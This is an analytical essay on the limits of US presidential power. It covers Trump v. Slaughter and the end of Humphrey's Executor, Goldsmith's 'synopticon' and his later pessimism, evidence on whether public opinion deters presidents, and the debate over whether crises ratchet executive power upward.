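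In *Trump v. United States* (2024), prosecutors had charged Donald Trump over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The Court held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private ones. It granted Trump absolute immunity for his dealings with the Justice Department, including an alleged threat to replace the acting attorney general for refusing to support false claims of fraud. This connects fairly directly to the unitary executive theory, because if control of prosecutors belongs to the president alone, Congress cannot make it a crime for the president to misuse it.

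Roberts defended immunity by arguing that without it, presidents would hesitate to act and each administration might prosecute the last. Those are real dangers, though no earlier president had seemed paralysed by them. The ruling does not protect officials who commit crimes on the president's orders, and they must hope for a pardon. Officials who refuse such orders can be fired, and *Slaughter* made that easier.

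### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

Trump first nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he dismissed her and the other Democratic commissioner. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump also dismissed dozens of officials protected by similar laws, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

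Slaughter won in the lower courts, which had little choice because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same statutory words. The Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while she sued, as it had already done with members of two other boards. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump, six to three. Roberts wrote that the FTC enforces some 80 statutes, makes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies in court, recently winning a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. He concluded that all of this is executive power, so the president may dismiss the commissioners at will. The Court also overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

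The two sides' main historical disagreement is about what Congress settled in 1789. Roberts argued that if Congress recognised then that the Constitution gave the president the power of removal, later Congresses could not restrict it, just as they could not restrict the power to pardon. Sotomayor replied that the House had debated whether the Senate must consent to dismissals, but had never voted on whether Congress could require a good reason for them. Both cited Prakash. Roberts used a 2023 article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai as evidence that the first Congress thought the president had a constitutional power of removal. Sotomayor used a 2006 article in which Prakash found that the Decision of 1789 did not settle whether Congress could modify that power.

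The two citations are compatible, which weakens the majority's argument more than the dissent's. The votes of 1789 show that the president could dismiss department heads without asking the Senate. Roberts needed a further premise to reach a rule against every protection from removal, namely that Congress cannot limit a power the president holds under the Constitution. Madison said as much in the debate. But that same summer he suggested that the comptroller of the treasury, whose duties were like a judge's, should perhaps not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts answers that Madison's actual proposal would still have let the president remove the comptroller.

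Sotomayor has her own difficulty with *Humphrey's Executor*. The 1935 Court upheld the commissioners' protection from removal because it thought the FTC had no executive power, and she does not claim that this is true today. She relies instead on later cases, on 140 years of laws creating protected commissions, and on Congress having designed much of the government around a ruling it had good reason to trust. These arguments make a strong case for keeping the precedent, but a weaker case that it was right.

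### The agencies affected and the exception for the Federal Reserve

*Slaughter* formally applies only to the FTC's commissioners, but its reasoning covers any official who makes rules for private parties, judges disputes between them or takes them to court. Sotomayor listed the bodies that oversee energy supplies, nuclear power, chemical accidents and dangerous consumer products. The ruling probably also covers the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never had written protection from dismissal, but it had been independent in practice "until today", as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion.

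Of the agencies on Sotomayor's list, the Merit Systems Protection Board may matter most for checking a president. It hears appeals from civil servants who say the government dismissed them unlawfully. Civil servants could still have legal protection, but a president who can replace the board's members has considerable influence over how well that protection works.

The Court did not say whether Congress may still protect civil servants. Gillian Metzger, an expert on administrative law, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the argument's logic extended to lower-ranking officers. Older precedents still support protecting them, so Trump may not gain that control. But he can also get around the usual protections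 without relying on the Constitution, because the law exempts policymaking jobs, and in 2026 the administration put tens of thousands more positions into that category.

The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the central bank's governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a majority of five held that Congress may restrict the removal of governors and that Trump should have given Cook notice and a chance to respond. She kept her job while her lawsuit continued. The Court has not decided whether the allegation, if true, would justify removing her.

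Roberts explained the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept free of presidential control in 1791 and 1816. He wrote that the founders knew the danger of letting politicians manipulate money. The modern Federal Reserve, however, also regulates banks and can impose fines of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power on the reasoning of *Slaughter*. Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Kavanaugh acknowledged that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy. The exception is probably wise, but it suggests that the justices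 were willing to relax the theory where the likely damage was large and easy to see.

### Restoration or slow accretion?

The legal change was, in most respects, a slow accretion. One justice held the theory's central position in 1988, and six did in 2026. Each of the intervening rulings settled a fairly narrow dispute and left *Humphrey's Executor* formally in place. The Court then cited those rulings as proof that the precedent had already eroded. Sotomayor accused her colleagues of using their past mistakes to support new ones. *A President Unbound*, a critical essay in the California Law Review, argues that *Slaughter* in effect overruled *Morrison* too, without saying so.

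Presidential power expanded here without any president having to defy anyone. Presidents nominated judges, the Senate confirmed them, and the judges interpreted the Constitution. Trump had chosen three of the six justices in the majority. The same Court ruled against him on tariffs earlier in 2026, so the justices were not simply obeying him, but they agreed with him about who should control the executive branch. A count of how often courts stop presidents would miss this change, because a court enlarged the president's power.

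The dismissals themselves were abrupt. Trump openly removed dozens of officials within months, against the wording of the statutes, and they promptly sued. Checks are supposed to catch such flagrant acts, and lower courts did order several of the officials back to work. The Supreme Court then approved what he had done. An abuse has to be visible before anyone can reverse it, but visibility does little good if the court with the final say does not consider it an abuse.

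Supporters of the ruling would reject that description. On their account, the framers gave the president this control, Congress took some of it away from 1887 onwards, and the Court has now given it back. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), an article for a law firm that campaigns for limited government, argues that protected commissioners could make policy and bring cases against people with no meaningful check on them. That is an overstatement, since courts could overturn the commissioners' decisions, and presidents chose the chair and influenced the budget. But the supporters' larger point is serious. Schlesinger complained that presidents had taken powers from Congress, and if Roberts has read the Constitution correctly, controlling the FTC's commissioners was never one of Congress's powers.

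Gorsuch, who joined the majority, identified a problem with calling the ruling a restoration. Congress gave the independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought presidents could not use those powers. The ruling lets presidents use them. A business that has offended the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but a president can now follow it with a new rule from a second agency and a penalty from a third. George Washington could dismiss his department heads, but he had no such agencies to command. Trump also seems to have seen the ruling as adding to presidential power. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that he praised it for "greatly increasing Presidential Power".

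So although *Slaughter* is a ruling about control, it also made the presidency more powerful. Control still has practical limits, because a president must find out which officials are resisting and recruit replacements, unless AI systems can take over some of that work. Gorsuch wants the Court to follow the ruling by stopping Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies. His colleagues have been reluctant, and in 2025 they rejected such a challenge to a telephone and internet subsidy that the Federal Communications Commission runs.

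Congress, which created these agencies, can also abolish them, divide them up or take back the powers it gave them, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of *Slaughter*. Each of these steps requires a law, which the president can veto. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect", because a simple majority is enough to give a power away but not to recover it over a veto. The incoming Democratic majorities will have the same problem, so their remaining tools will be agencies' budgets and the confirmation of new members.

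Procedural rules are a more modest option, which the Court has never questioned. Congress could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, or require a majority large enough that at least one member of the opposition party has to agree. A president could still dismiss the opposition members, but the commission could not act until the Senate had confirmed replacements. This would restrain a president who wanted to use the agency against opponents, but would do little to restrain one who wanted it to stop enforcing the law.

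## The case that the checks hold

Jack Goldsmith's *Power and Constraint* (2012) is the best-known modern argument that the checks work. It relies heavily on officials inside the executive branch, where the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more control. In 2003 Goldsmith took charge of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises presidents on what the law allows. He withdrew an opinion that had cleared the way for the torture of suspected terrorists, and resigned within a year. Despite this experience, he argued in the book that the years after September 2001 had produced an unusually accountable presidency. Other scholars who doubt that the presidency is imperial credit politics more than law for constraining it.

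### A president whom many people watch

Goldsmith thought that "giant distributed networks of lawyers, investigators, and auditors", many of whom work for the president, now helped Congress and the courts restrain a wartime president. *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson, 2014) traces these networks to a bargain that Congress struck with the intelligence agencies after exposing their abuses in the 1970s. The agencies could go on acting in secret, but the president had to approve each covert action personally and report it to congressional committees. The agencies brought in lawyers to make sure that they complied. By the time Goldsmith wrote, more than a hundred officials, about ten of them lawyers, typically reviewed a covert action before it went ahead.

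Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs that Schlesinger had wanted to abolish in 1999, could read any record in their agencies and refer crimes to prosecutors. Military lawyers could veto a target. Paul Mirengoff, a retired lawyer, wrote in a review for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, that the army deployed two or three lawyers with every brigade. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, once escaped because a lawyer advised against striking a building that probably had civilians inside.

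Outside the government, reporters published leaked secrets, and advocacy groups used them in lawsuits and campaigns. After a Pakistani newspaper printed the tail number of a suspicious aircraft, amateurs online traced it to a Massachusetts company that was a front for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Their discovery helped expose the agency's secret prisons. Goldsmith called the whole arrangement a "synopticon" because many people watch one president. The term reverses Jeremy Bentham's "panopticon", a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate.

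The CIA's interrogation programme is his best example of how these people reinforce one another. Justice Department lawyers had approved its methods in advance, and at first nobody outside could challenge them. Then officials leaked details, the agency's inspector general opened an investigation, and photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Advocacy groups campaigned on the revelations. In 2005 a Congress controlled by the president's own party restricted interrogation by law. George W. Bush signed the law with a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief, which might have been enough to keep the programme going. But CIA staff now feared prosecution, and the agency refused to continue without new legal assurances. This halted a programme that the White House wanted to continue, although in 2007 the administration approved a shorter list of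 techniques and the CIA used some of them again.

Goldsmith's other main evidence is that Barack Obama kept many of Bush's counterterrorism policies, including military detention without trial and trials before military commissions, even though he had condemned Bush's policies as a candidate. Goldsmith argues that the policies had changed before Obama took office. Courts, Congress and officials had forced Bush to drop or amend the worst of them, and the rest now had the approval of other branches, so even a critic could adopt them. If two presidents with such different views ended up with similar policies, the institutions around them probably shaped those policies more than their own views did.

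### Changed conduct or better legal cover?

Obama's record is weaker evidence than it first appears. The political scientist Zeisberg (2013), in *Review of Jack Goldsmith, Power and Constraint*, points out that Obama may have come to think the policies wise, or may just have found them too entrenched to undo. In some cases, such as moving prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay, Congress stood in his way. Mirengoff doubts the explanation because presidents rarely give up power. If nobody had resisted Bush, Obama might have inherited even broader powers and kept those too. Schlesinger's supporters could also cite Obama's record, because he kept emergency powers that he had inherited and campaigned against.

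Zeisberg also argues that similar policies don't make the two presidents equivalent. Obama turned down new detention powers that some in Congress offered him, whereas Bush had resisted any review. Goldsmith dismissed Obama's concern for legal authority as "prettier wrapping", but that concern matters because restraining an unwilling president takes years of work by lawyers, reporters and legislators, and people suffer the consequences in the meantime.

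Baher Azmy, legal director of the Center for Constitutional Rights, had done some of that work. The Center filed the first lawsuits for Guantánamo prisoners in 2002, when few others would. Goldsmith credits the group with courage but argues that its lawsuits, which were meant to end detention without trial, led to court decisions and reforms that made such detention legitimate. In *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, Azmy replies that Goldsmith describes how the system works and then treats the description as proof that it works well. He also thinks a presidency cannot be properly accountable if nobody senior answers for torture.

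The record on punishment supports Azmy up to a point. According to Mirengoff, the CIA's internal investigations sent about twenty cases to the Justice Department, and only one led to a prosecution. Mirengoff thinks even this was persecution, since the agents had relied on official legal advice. Goldsmith answers that being investigated for years is itself a deterrent. The CIA's former top lawyer, John Rizzo, told him that the inquiries had "changed the Agency forever". That may be true of the agency's staff, but the people who designed and approved the programme had much less to fear, and a future president would need to recruit them first.

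Critics also disagree about what the courts achieved. Zeisberg argues that the Supreme Court used bold language about prisoners' rights but let the government decide much of what those rights meant in practice. Mortenson counts 32 rulings in favour of Guantánamo prisoners and 27 against, and notes that more than 80 per cent of the winners had gone free by 2012. Many others left before a judge ruled on their cases, perhaps because the government expected to lose. So the lawsuits changed what happened to individual prisoners. But in 2011 the government still held more than 170 men at Guantánamo without charge or trial, and Goldsmith counted the firmer legal basis for such detention as a success. By that standard, a check can work as intended and leave a presidential power more secure than before.

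Zeisberg's most serious criticism concerns the decisions a president makes before the checks begin to operate. In 2001 Bush chose to treat the attacks as an act of war and to define the enemy very broadly, and he later linked the attacks to Iraq. These choices shaped the next decade more than any interrogation memo did, and no inspector general or military lawyer had a chance to review them. Zeisberg compares them to Polk's troop movements in 1846, which left Congress debating how to defend American soldiers rather than whether to start a war. *Power and Constraint* does little to answer this objection, since the networks it describes mostly respond to what a president has already begun.

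### Politics where law fails

Two other law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, think Goldsmith's side puts too much faith in law. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that James Madison's system, in which the branches watch and check one another, has collapsed. They call legal limits on the executive "shaky in normal times and weak or nonexistent in times of crisis". In their account, the president can act first, and Congress and the judges must then decide what they can and will do about it, which is more a political question than a legal one.

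Posner and Vermeule's best evidence, like Rudalevige's, is that later Congresses failed to enforce the laws passed after Watergate. Once the public loses interest in a scandal, party loyalty and the many hurdles to passing anything keep Congress from responding when a president tests the law, as Bill Clinton did in Kosovo and Obama did in Libya. Unlike Rudalevige, Posner and Vermeule find this tolerable, and they reject the idea that each crisis ratchets presidential power upwards. They think that politics restrains presidents well enough. Presidents need voters to support them and the public to believe them, so they often limit themselves to win trust, for example by appointing members of the other party or accepting an independent inquiry. Posner and Vermeule also think that a rich and well-educated electorate makes tyranny unlikely.

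Schlesinger might have agreed with part of this. Mortenson thinks it badly underrates law, and his best counterexample is Goldsmith himself. At the Office of Legal Counsel, Goldsmith spent months looking for a lawful basis for a counterterrorism programme he considered important, and could not find one. David Addington, the vice-president's lawyer, warned him that the blood of a hundred thousand people would be on his hands after the next attack. Goldsmith still did not sign, though an official who cared only about policy or about pleasing the White House would have.

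Posner and Vermeule could reply that Goldsmith's respect for the law was just another political preference. Mortenson anticipates this reply and says it would turn a radical claim into a dispute about words. If "politics" includes obeying the law because it is the law, no example could prove them wrong. He also fears that their argument could help make itself true. Legal limits work partly because officials believe in them, and scholars who keep telling officials that such limits are a sham may weaken that belief.

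Law and politics are also harder to separate than *The Executive Unbound* implies. Nixon lost his political support largely because a court had forced him to hand over the recordings that incriminated him. Voters can only punish what they know about, and they often learn about secret programmes from investigators with a legal right to see the files.

### Does public opinion deter presidents?

If politics is the main restraint, presidents should act more cautiously when the public is against them. In *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*, the political scientists Christenson and Kriner (2020) argue that presidents do. Like Posner and Vermeule, they think Congress and the courts can seldom formally block a president who acts alone. But an unpopular act can reduce support in Congress for the president's other plans and hurt the president's party at the next election. Presidents who foresee these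 consequences often decide not to act.

Scholars had long suspected the opposite, that weak presidents issue more orders because they cannot get anything through Congress. Christenson and Kriner (2019), in *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, tested the two ideas against each other using executive orders from 1953 to 2018. They counted an order as significant if The New York Times covered it within a year, and compared the number of significant orders with the president's approval rating in Gallup polls. According to *Presidents and Popularity*, Dey's summary for the American Political Science Association, they repeated the analysis with a measure that drew on histories, magazines and law reviews.

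To test whether approval ratings help to predict the number of significant orders, researchers first predict that number from the numbers in earlier periods, then add past approval ratings to the model. If the prediction improves by more than chance would explain, they say that approval "Granger-causes" orders, after the economist Clive Granger. They can reverse the test to see whether past orders help to predict approval. Christenson and Kriner found that a rise in approval increased the number of significant orders and a fall reduced it, while orders had no systematic effect on approval. They also found no sign that presidents issued more such orders when they faced a hostile Congress.

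The finding counts against the idea that unpopular presidents turn to executive orders as a last resort. It is weaker evidence that fear of the public explains the pattern, because Granger's test shows only which change comes first, and something else could drive both. For instance, a foreign attack tends to make a president popular almost at once and then leads to a series of emergency orders. And if popularity does free presidents to act alone, the check is weakest just after a disaster, when Schlesinger thought presidents gained the most power.

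Christenson and Kriner also argue that major unilateral acts are rarer than talk of an imperial presidency suggests. In a 2020 article for the political science site Good Authority, they report that from 1981 to 2018 presidents issued only about ten executive orders a year that The New York Times mentioned even once. Counting every kind of executive action from 1977 to 2018 raises the average to just over a dozen. Most of the acts that pollsters asked about were popular, and support averaged 58 per cent for Bush's and 55 per cent for Obama's.

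Presidents also backed down. Clinton drafted an order in 1993 to let gay people serve openly in the military, and Trump drafted one in 2017 to loosen the limits on torture by the CIA. Both drafts proved unpopular, so neither president issued his order. Trump also stopped separating migrant families at the border after a public outcry. Bush did send more troops to Iraq in 2007 against the wishes of both Congress and the public, but Christenson and Kriner regard such defiance as historically rare.

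These counts measure how often presidents act, not how much power each action involves. Truman's decision to fight in Korea would count once, as would a minor order that happened to interest a reporter. A covert programme would not count until someone exposed it. The popularity figures are more persuasive, although they cover only the actions that pollsters chose to ask about.

Few Americans object to unilateral action on principle, according to Christenson and Kriner's book, so someone has to persuade them to oppose it. To find out who can, the two ran experiments in national surveys, where only some respondents read criticism of a president's action. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) reports five such experiments, in which criticism from Congress reduced support for a range of foreign and domestic actions. The criticism had the most influence when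 members said that the president was taking over Congress's powers, and this constitutional objection worked better coming from them than from other critics. *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism* describes two further experiments, which suggest that even speculation about a court challenge can matter.

Congress may therefore be able to restrain a president without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, since members can hold hearings and give speeches without one. But members have to be willing to criticise the president, and surveys of how people react to criticism don't measure that willingness. If members of the president's party stay silent, the public hears only from opponents, whom the president's supporters may ignore.

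Christenson and Kriner saw a bigger problem in Trump's first term. He acted unilaterally only slightly more often than his predecessors, but his actions generally pleased his core supporters and displeased most other people. Of the actions for which Christenson and Kriner found polls, only his third ban on travel from certain countries had more supporters than opponents. They wrote that if future presidents feel free to act with only a small base behind them, "the strongest remaining check on presidential imperialism may become obsolete".

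That caveat has become more important in Trump's second term, when he has no re-election to lose. Voters did punish his party in the midterms, but the theory depends on presidents holding back because they fear punishment. Most presidents in Christenson and Kriner's data wanted broad approval. Their book makes the same assumption when it calls fears of an imperial presidency overblown "as long as presidents are concerned with public opinion".

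### What Goldsmith thinks now

By 2025 Goldsmith was warning that much of the system he had described in 2012 was gone. That April he told The New York Times that Trump was cutting out the Office of Legal Counsel so that "the president can do whatever he wants", according to the *In the Media* page of Executive Functions, the newsletter he co-writes. He went further in an August panel discussion, published in The UnPopulist as *Why Courts Can't Save America From This President*. He said the administration had eliminated "all internal legal resistance" except in the solicitor general's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court and needs the justices to trust it. Another panellist, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, pointed out that the administration had summarily dismissed inspectors general.

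The synopticon relied on these people for information and for refusals. Goldsmith's account had assumed that a president would leave them in place, because removing them would look terrible and cause a fight. Trump removed them anyway. Goldsmith said many of the dismissals did not need a new constitutional theory, because the laws protecting officials were full of loopholes that only custom had kept presidents from using.

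Some of the outside watchers had also become easier to intimidate. Law firms and universities that sued over Trump's threats won in court, but others settled because the government could always find another way to hurt them. Goldsmith compared this to a shakedown. In other cases nobody was in a position to sue, as when Trump declined to enforce a law banning TikTok. Goldsmith still credited the lower courts with slowing the administration down through several dozen injunctions, which he said the government was obeying. He might be less confident about its compliance now, given how often judges in immigration cases have recorded violations.

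Goldsmith blames earlier presidents as well as Trump. In a May 2025 opinion article, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), he described a "downward spiral of constraints" in which each president builds on what the last one got away with. Obama had declined to enforce parts of some laws, and Joe Biden had dismissed an official whom a statute protected. Both parties objected to such moves when in opposition but used them in office. Goldsmith called for substantial new limits on the presidency, possibly through a constitutional amendment that would narrow the pardon power and let Congress block executive actions without passing a new law. He admitted that it was hard to see how the country would achieve this. Because Goldsmith wrote *Power and Constraint*, his argument is a large concession to Schlesinger, whose book he quotes in the article.

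Goldsmith's view of war powers is now close to Posner and Vermeule's. After American forces struck Iran in June 2025, Goldsmith (2025) wrote in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional* that he didn't know the answer, because nothing like a settled legal framework existed and the Supreme Court was unlikely ever to supply one. When Trump attacked Iran again in February 2026, Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that there are "only political constraints" on a president's use of force.

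He supported this by examining each of the supposed legal limits. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a president needs Congress's approval for an operation whose expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war. But Goldsmith knew of no case in which the office had used that test to tell a president no, and under its opinion on Libya, only prolonged and substantial fighting, usually with serious risk to American troops, would qualify. He called the War Powers Resolution "Swiss Cheese". Government lawyers read it as accepting that presidents may fight for 60 days without authorisation, and the State Department has argued that even this deadline does not apply to sufficiently limited operations. Congress could still cut off a war, and it has occasionally pushed presidents to end one, but Goldsmith thinks this tends to happen only after a disaster. He holds Congress as responsible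 as the president for the attack, since it funded the enormous military that made the attack possible.

Goldsmith's 2026 claim does not flatly contradict his 2012 book. The claim is about starting wars, while the book was mostly about how presidents fight them, through detention, interrogation and the choice of targets. But he has also found reason to doubt the restraints on how presidents fight. In September 2025 American forces attacked a boat and then reportedly struck again, killing two survivors in the water. Goldsmith wrote that if the reports were right, "there can be no legal justification" for the second strike. The military lawyers in his book were supposed to prevent this kind of killing.

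Goldsmith remains more hopeful about elections. In November 2025 he and Bauer warned that Trump might use the powers of his office, and possibly the armed forces, to resist midterm results he disliked. A year later, after the voting went ahead normally, they recorded a discussion for Executive Functions entitled "An Extraordinary Vindication of the Electoral Process". Less than two weeks later, Goldsmith asked whether the nominee for comptroller general, a deputy to Trump's budget director, was a threat to Congress. The comptroller general serves for fifteen years and runs the office that audits federal spending for Congress.

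## Whether presidential power rises like a ratchet

Goldsmith's "downward spiral of constraints" is one version of the common claim that presidential power rises easily but is hard to reduce. People often compare this to a ratchet, a wheel with a catch that stops it from slipping back. In the version that lawyers and economists have argued over, each crisis, such as a war, depression or attack, raises presidential power by more than the calm that follows lowers it. Schlesinger's history of the twentieth century has roughly this shape, although he never checked it against a measure of presidential power. A ratchet is hard to establish because quite different processes can leave a president with the same amount of power.

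### Different routes to the same level

A ratchet, steady growth and a cycle can all produce the same reading on an index of presidential power. On a hypothetical index that starts at 100, a crisis every ten years adds 20 points, and the president loses 15 of them when it ends. After four crises and forty years, this ratchet has raised the index to 120. Steady growth of half a point a year, regardless of events, would also raise it to 120. In a cycle, each calm period removes everything the crisis added, so the index ends at 100, but a final reading taken during a crisis could also be 120.

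| Pattern | Start | Year 2, height of the crisis | Year 4, crisis over | Year 10, eve of the next crisis | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | 100 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 120 |
| Steady trend | 100 | 101 | 102 | 105 | 120 |
| Cycle | 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady trend with temporary surges | 100 | 121 | 102 | 105 | 120 |

The bottom row shows the pattern most easily mistaken for a ratchet. The president's power grows for reasons unrelated to crises, and each crisis adds a surge that disappears completely. A historian who compared the eve of one crisis with the eve of the next would see a rise from 100 to 105, as with a ratchet, and would probably attribute it to the crisis. The historian could tell the two patterns apart only by looking at the calm years, from year 4 to year 10, when power stays level under a ratchet but keeps rising under a trend.

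To show that a war ratcheted up presidential power, one must show that it left presidents stronger than they would have become without it, and that the difference lasted. That presidents were stronger after a war than before it is weak evidence of this. A long-term trend and crisis-driven jumps may also occur together. Econlib, an online economics library, describes American government as growing along a century-long trend, with additional jumps during the world wars and the Great Depression.

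### What a crisis leaves behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the ratchet argument most fully in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The book covers the whole federal government, especially its authority over the economy. According to the Independent Institute, a free-market research group where Higgs later worked, the federal government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. Higgs attributed much of that growth to a few national emergencies.

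Coyne's *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* sets out the model's five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace until a crisis comes. The public then demands that officials "do something", and government expands quickly. It peaks, shrinks part of the way back, and resumes ordinary growth at a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis. Higgs claimed that crises add permanently to government growth, not that they cause all of it.

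Higgs thought the expansion happened because governments in a crisis prefer commands, which hide what a policy costs. A government that needs soldiers can offer enough pay to attract volunteers, but then everyone's taxes show what the war costs. If it drafts men at low pay instead, the soldiers bear much of the cost themselves, and that part appears in no budget. Price controls and compulsory orders to factories hide costs in a similar way. The public tolerates a policy longer when it cannot see its full cost, and the government ends up with new kinds of authority as well as more money.

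After a crisis, several things keep government from shrinking to its former size. A new agency's staff and the people it pays have strong reasons to defend it, while each taxpayer loses only a little by leaving it alone. Laws and court rulings from the crisis also remain as precedents. But Higgs put the most weight on changes in what people believe. When the government drops some of its wartime controls, people conclude that emergency powers are less dangerous than critics had warned. Some people have benefited from the new arrangements and want to keep them. Officials have learned to run the controls with less annoyance to everyone else, and young people have never known anything different.

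These changes are hard to count. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs takes an example from a biography of Henry Stimson, who ran the War Department from 1940 to 1945. According to the biographer, wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". They went back to their law offices and universities with new contacts and beliefs, and many of Stimson's circle later directed American policy in the Cold War. This effect of the war would not appear in any budget, though it may have mattered more than the effects that did appear there.

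Higgs also thought that the ratchet worked fully only after the Progressive Era, the period of reform around the start of the twentieth century, when American elites came to expect government to manage the economy. This would explain why the presidency shrank after the Civil War but not after the Second World War. It is also a problem for the theory, because the change of belief that made the ratchet possible happened mostly in peacetime. Crises therefore cannot have been the only cause of lasting growth, and may not have been the main one.

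Applying the model to presidents takes a further step, because a larger government need not mean a stronger president. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 and the National Labor Relations Board in 1935, and presidents long allowed both a good deal of independence. After *Slaughter*, presidents can probably control both. If so, part of what the Depression added to presidential power arrived some ninety years later, and comparing the presidency in 1929 and 1939 would not show it. Econlib describes a similar delay with the Social Security Act of 1935, which extended the government's power at once but had no major effect on federal spending for two decades.

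The political scientist Sarah Burns applies the ratchet to war powers. According to RealClearHistory's *The Long History of Presidential Discretion* (2025), she holds that early presidents usually sought approval from Congress before using force and that power rebalanced once the fighting ended. She thinks this pattern eroded after the Spanish–American War of 1898 and has now almost disappeared. Her turning point is nearly half a century earlier than Schlesinger's, before the United States had a large peacetime army or permanent alliances. If she is right, the Cold War sped up a change already under way.

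### Is there anything to stop power from falling?

After September 2001, civil libertarians used the ratchet to argue that judges should resist the president, saying that a court that gives way in an emergency overlooks the permanent damage. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, answered that nobody had explained how the ratchet was supposed to work. If voters and legislators can give a president more power in a war, they can presumably take it back afterwards unless something stops them. Posner and Vermeule also doubted that people would be naive enough to keep granting powers on the same terms. Anyone who knew that emergency powers were never given back would grant fewer of them, or grant them for a limited time.

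Posner and Vermeule also argued that long-term changes in technology and population explain the rise of executive power more plausibly than repeated emergencies do. They accused their opponents of ignoring movement in the other direction, such as the growth of individual rights. And they questioned whether a ratchet would be bad, since the old state of affairs it prevents a return to was sometimes worth abandoning.

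Vermeule (2008) later examined the ratchet's upward step, when an emergency is said to expand presidential power, in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*. In the days after the attacks of September 2001, the White House asked Congress for authority to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", and to spend whatever the president thought necessary. Vermeule describes how congressional leaders refused both requests and limited the authorisation to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Minutes before the vote, they also refused a request to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly allowed military force at home.

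The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and police powers six weeks after the attacks, had a similar history. The administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. Congress limited this detention to seven days and guaranteed that review. House Republicans insisted, over vehement objections from the president's negotiators, that many of the more controversial powers expire at the end of 2005.

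Vermeule concludes that presidents get substantially less in an emergency than they ask for. That is true of these laws, though he acknowledges that the administration expected some of its requests to be cut. The limits also weakened later. Presidents used the 2001 authorisation against groups that had played no part in the attacks. When the Patriot Act's temporary powers were due to expire, Congress extended them briefly, made modest changes and then made most of them permanent.

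Congress kept an expiry date on two of those powers, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It renewed them several times, but they lapsed in 2020 when it failed to agree on another renewal. The permanent powers stayed. This suggests that the ratchet depends on the obstacle Gorsuch pointed to in *Slaughter*, the president's veto over any law that would take a power back. An expiry date removes that obstacle because supporters of the power have to win a vote to keep it.

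Posner and Vermeule were therefore wrong to say that there is no mechanism, at least for powers that Congress grants by law. Laws restraining the president are also hard to repeal, but presidents sign grants of power more readily than limits, so the difficulty of repeal favours them more often than not. A stronger objection is that the mechanism has little to do with emergencies, since Congress also grants power in quiet years and the veto protects those grants just as well. The mechanism explains why presidential power seldom falls, but leaves open whether crises make it rise.

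Mark Tushnet, another law professor, responded in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004). He granted that the evidence for ratchets was weak, but argued that many officials want more control over the public before any emergency begins, and that opposition holds them back. In his account, an attack weakens the opposition more than it changes what officials want. Officials can then pass measures they already favoured, and they have a reason to exaggerate the threat while the opportunity lasts.

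In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) had "no quarrel" with Tushnet's main conclusions and called the idea that emergencies widen what is politically possible "clearly correct", but they disagreed with his pessimism. They wrote that the Civil War brought Americans emancipation, and the Depression brought them Social Security, labour regulation and the administrative state. Wars have also often given more people the vote, because governments find it hard to refuse people they have asked to fight.

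This is a persuasive defence of emergencies, but it weakens the claim that technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than crises do. The administrative state is a large part of what presidents now command, and in 2004 Posner and Vermeule credited it to the Depression. If an emergency allows a change that is normally hard to make, and the change is then equally hard to undo, the result is very close to the ratchet they had rejected. The main difference is that the lasting changes can be good and can go in any political direction.

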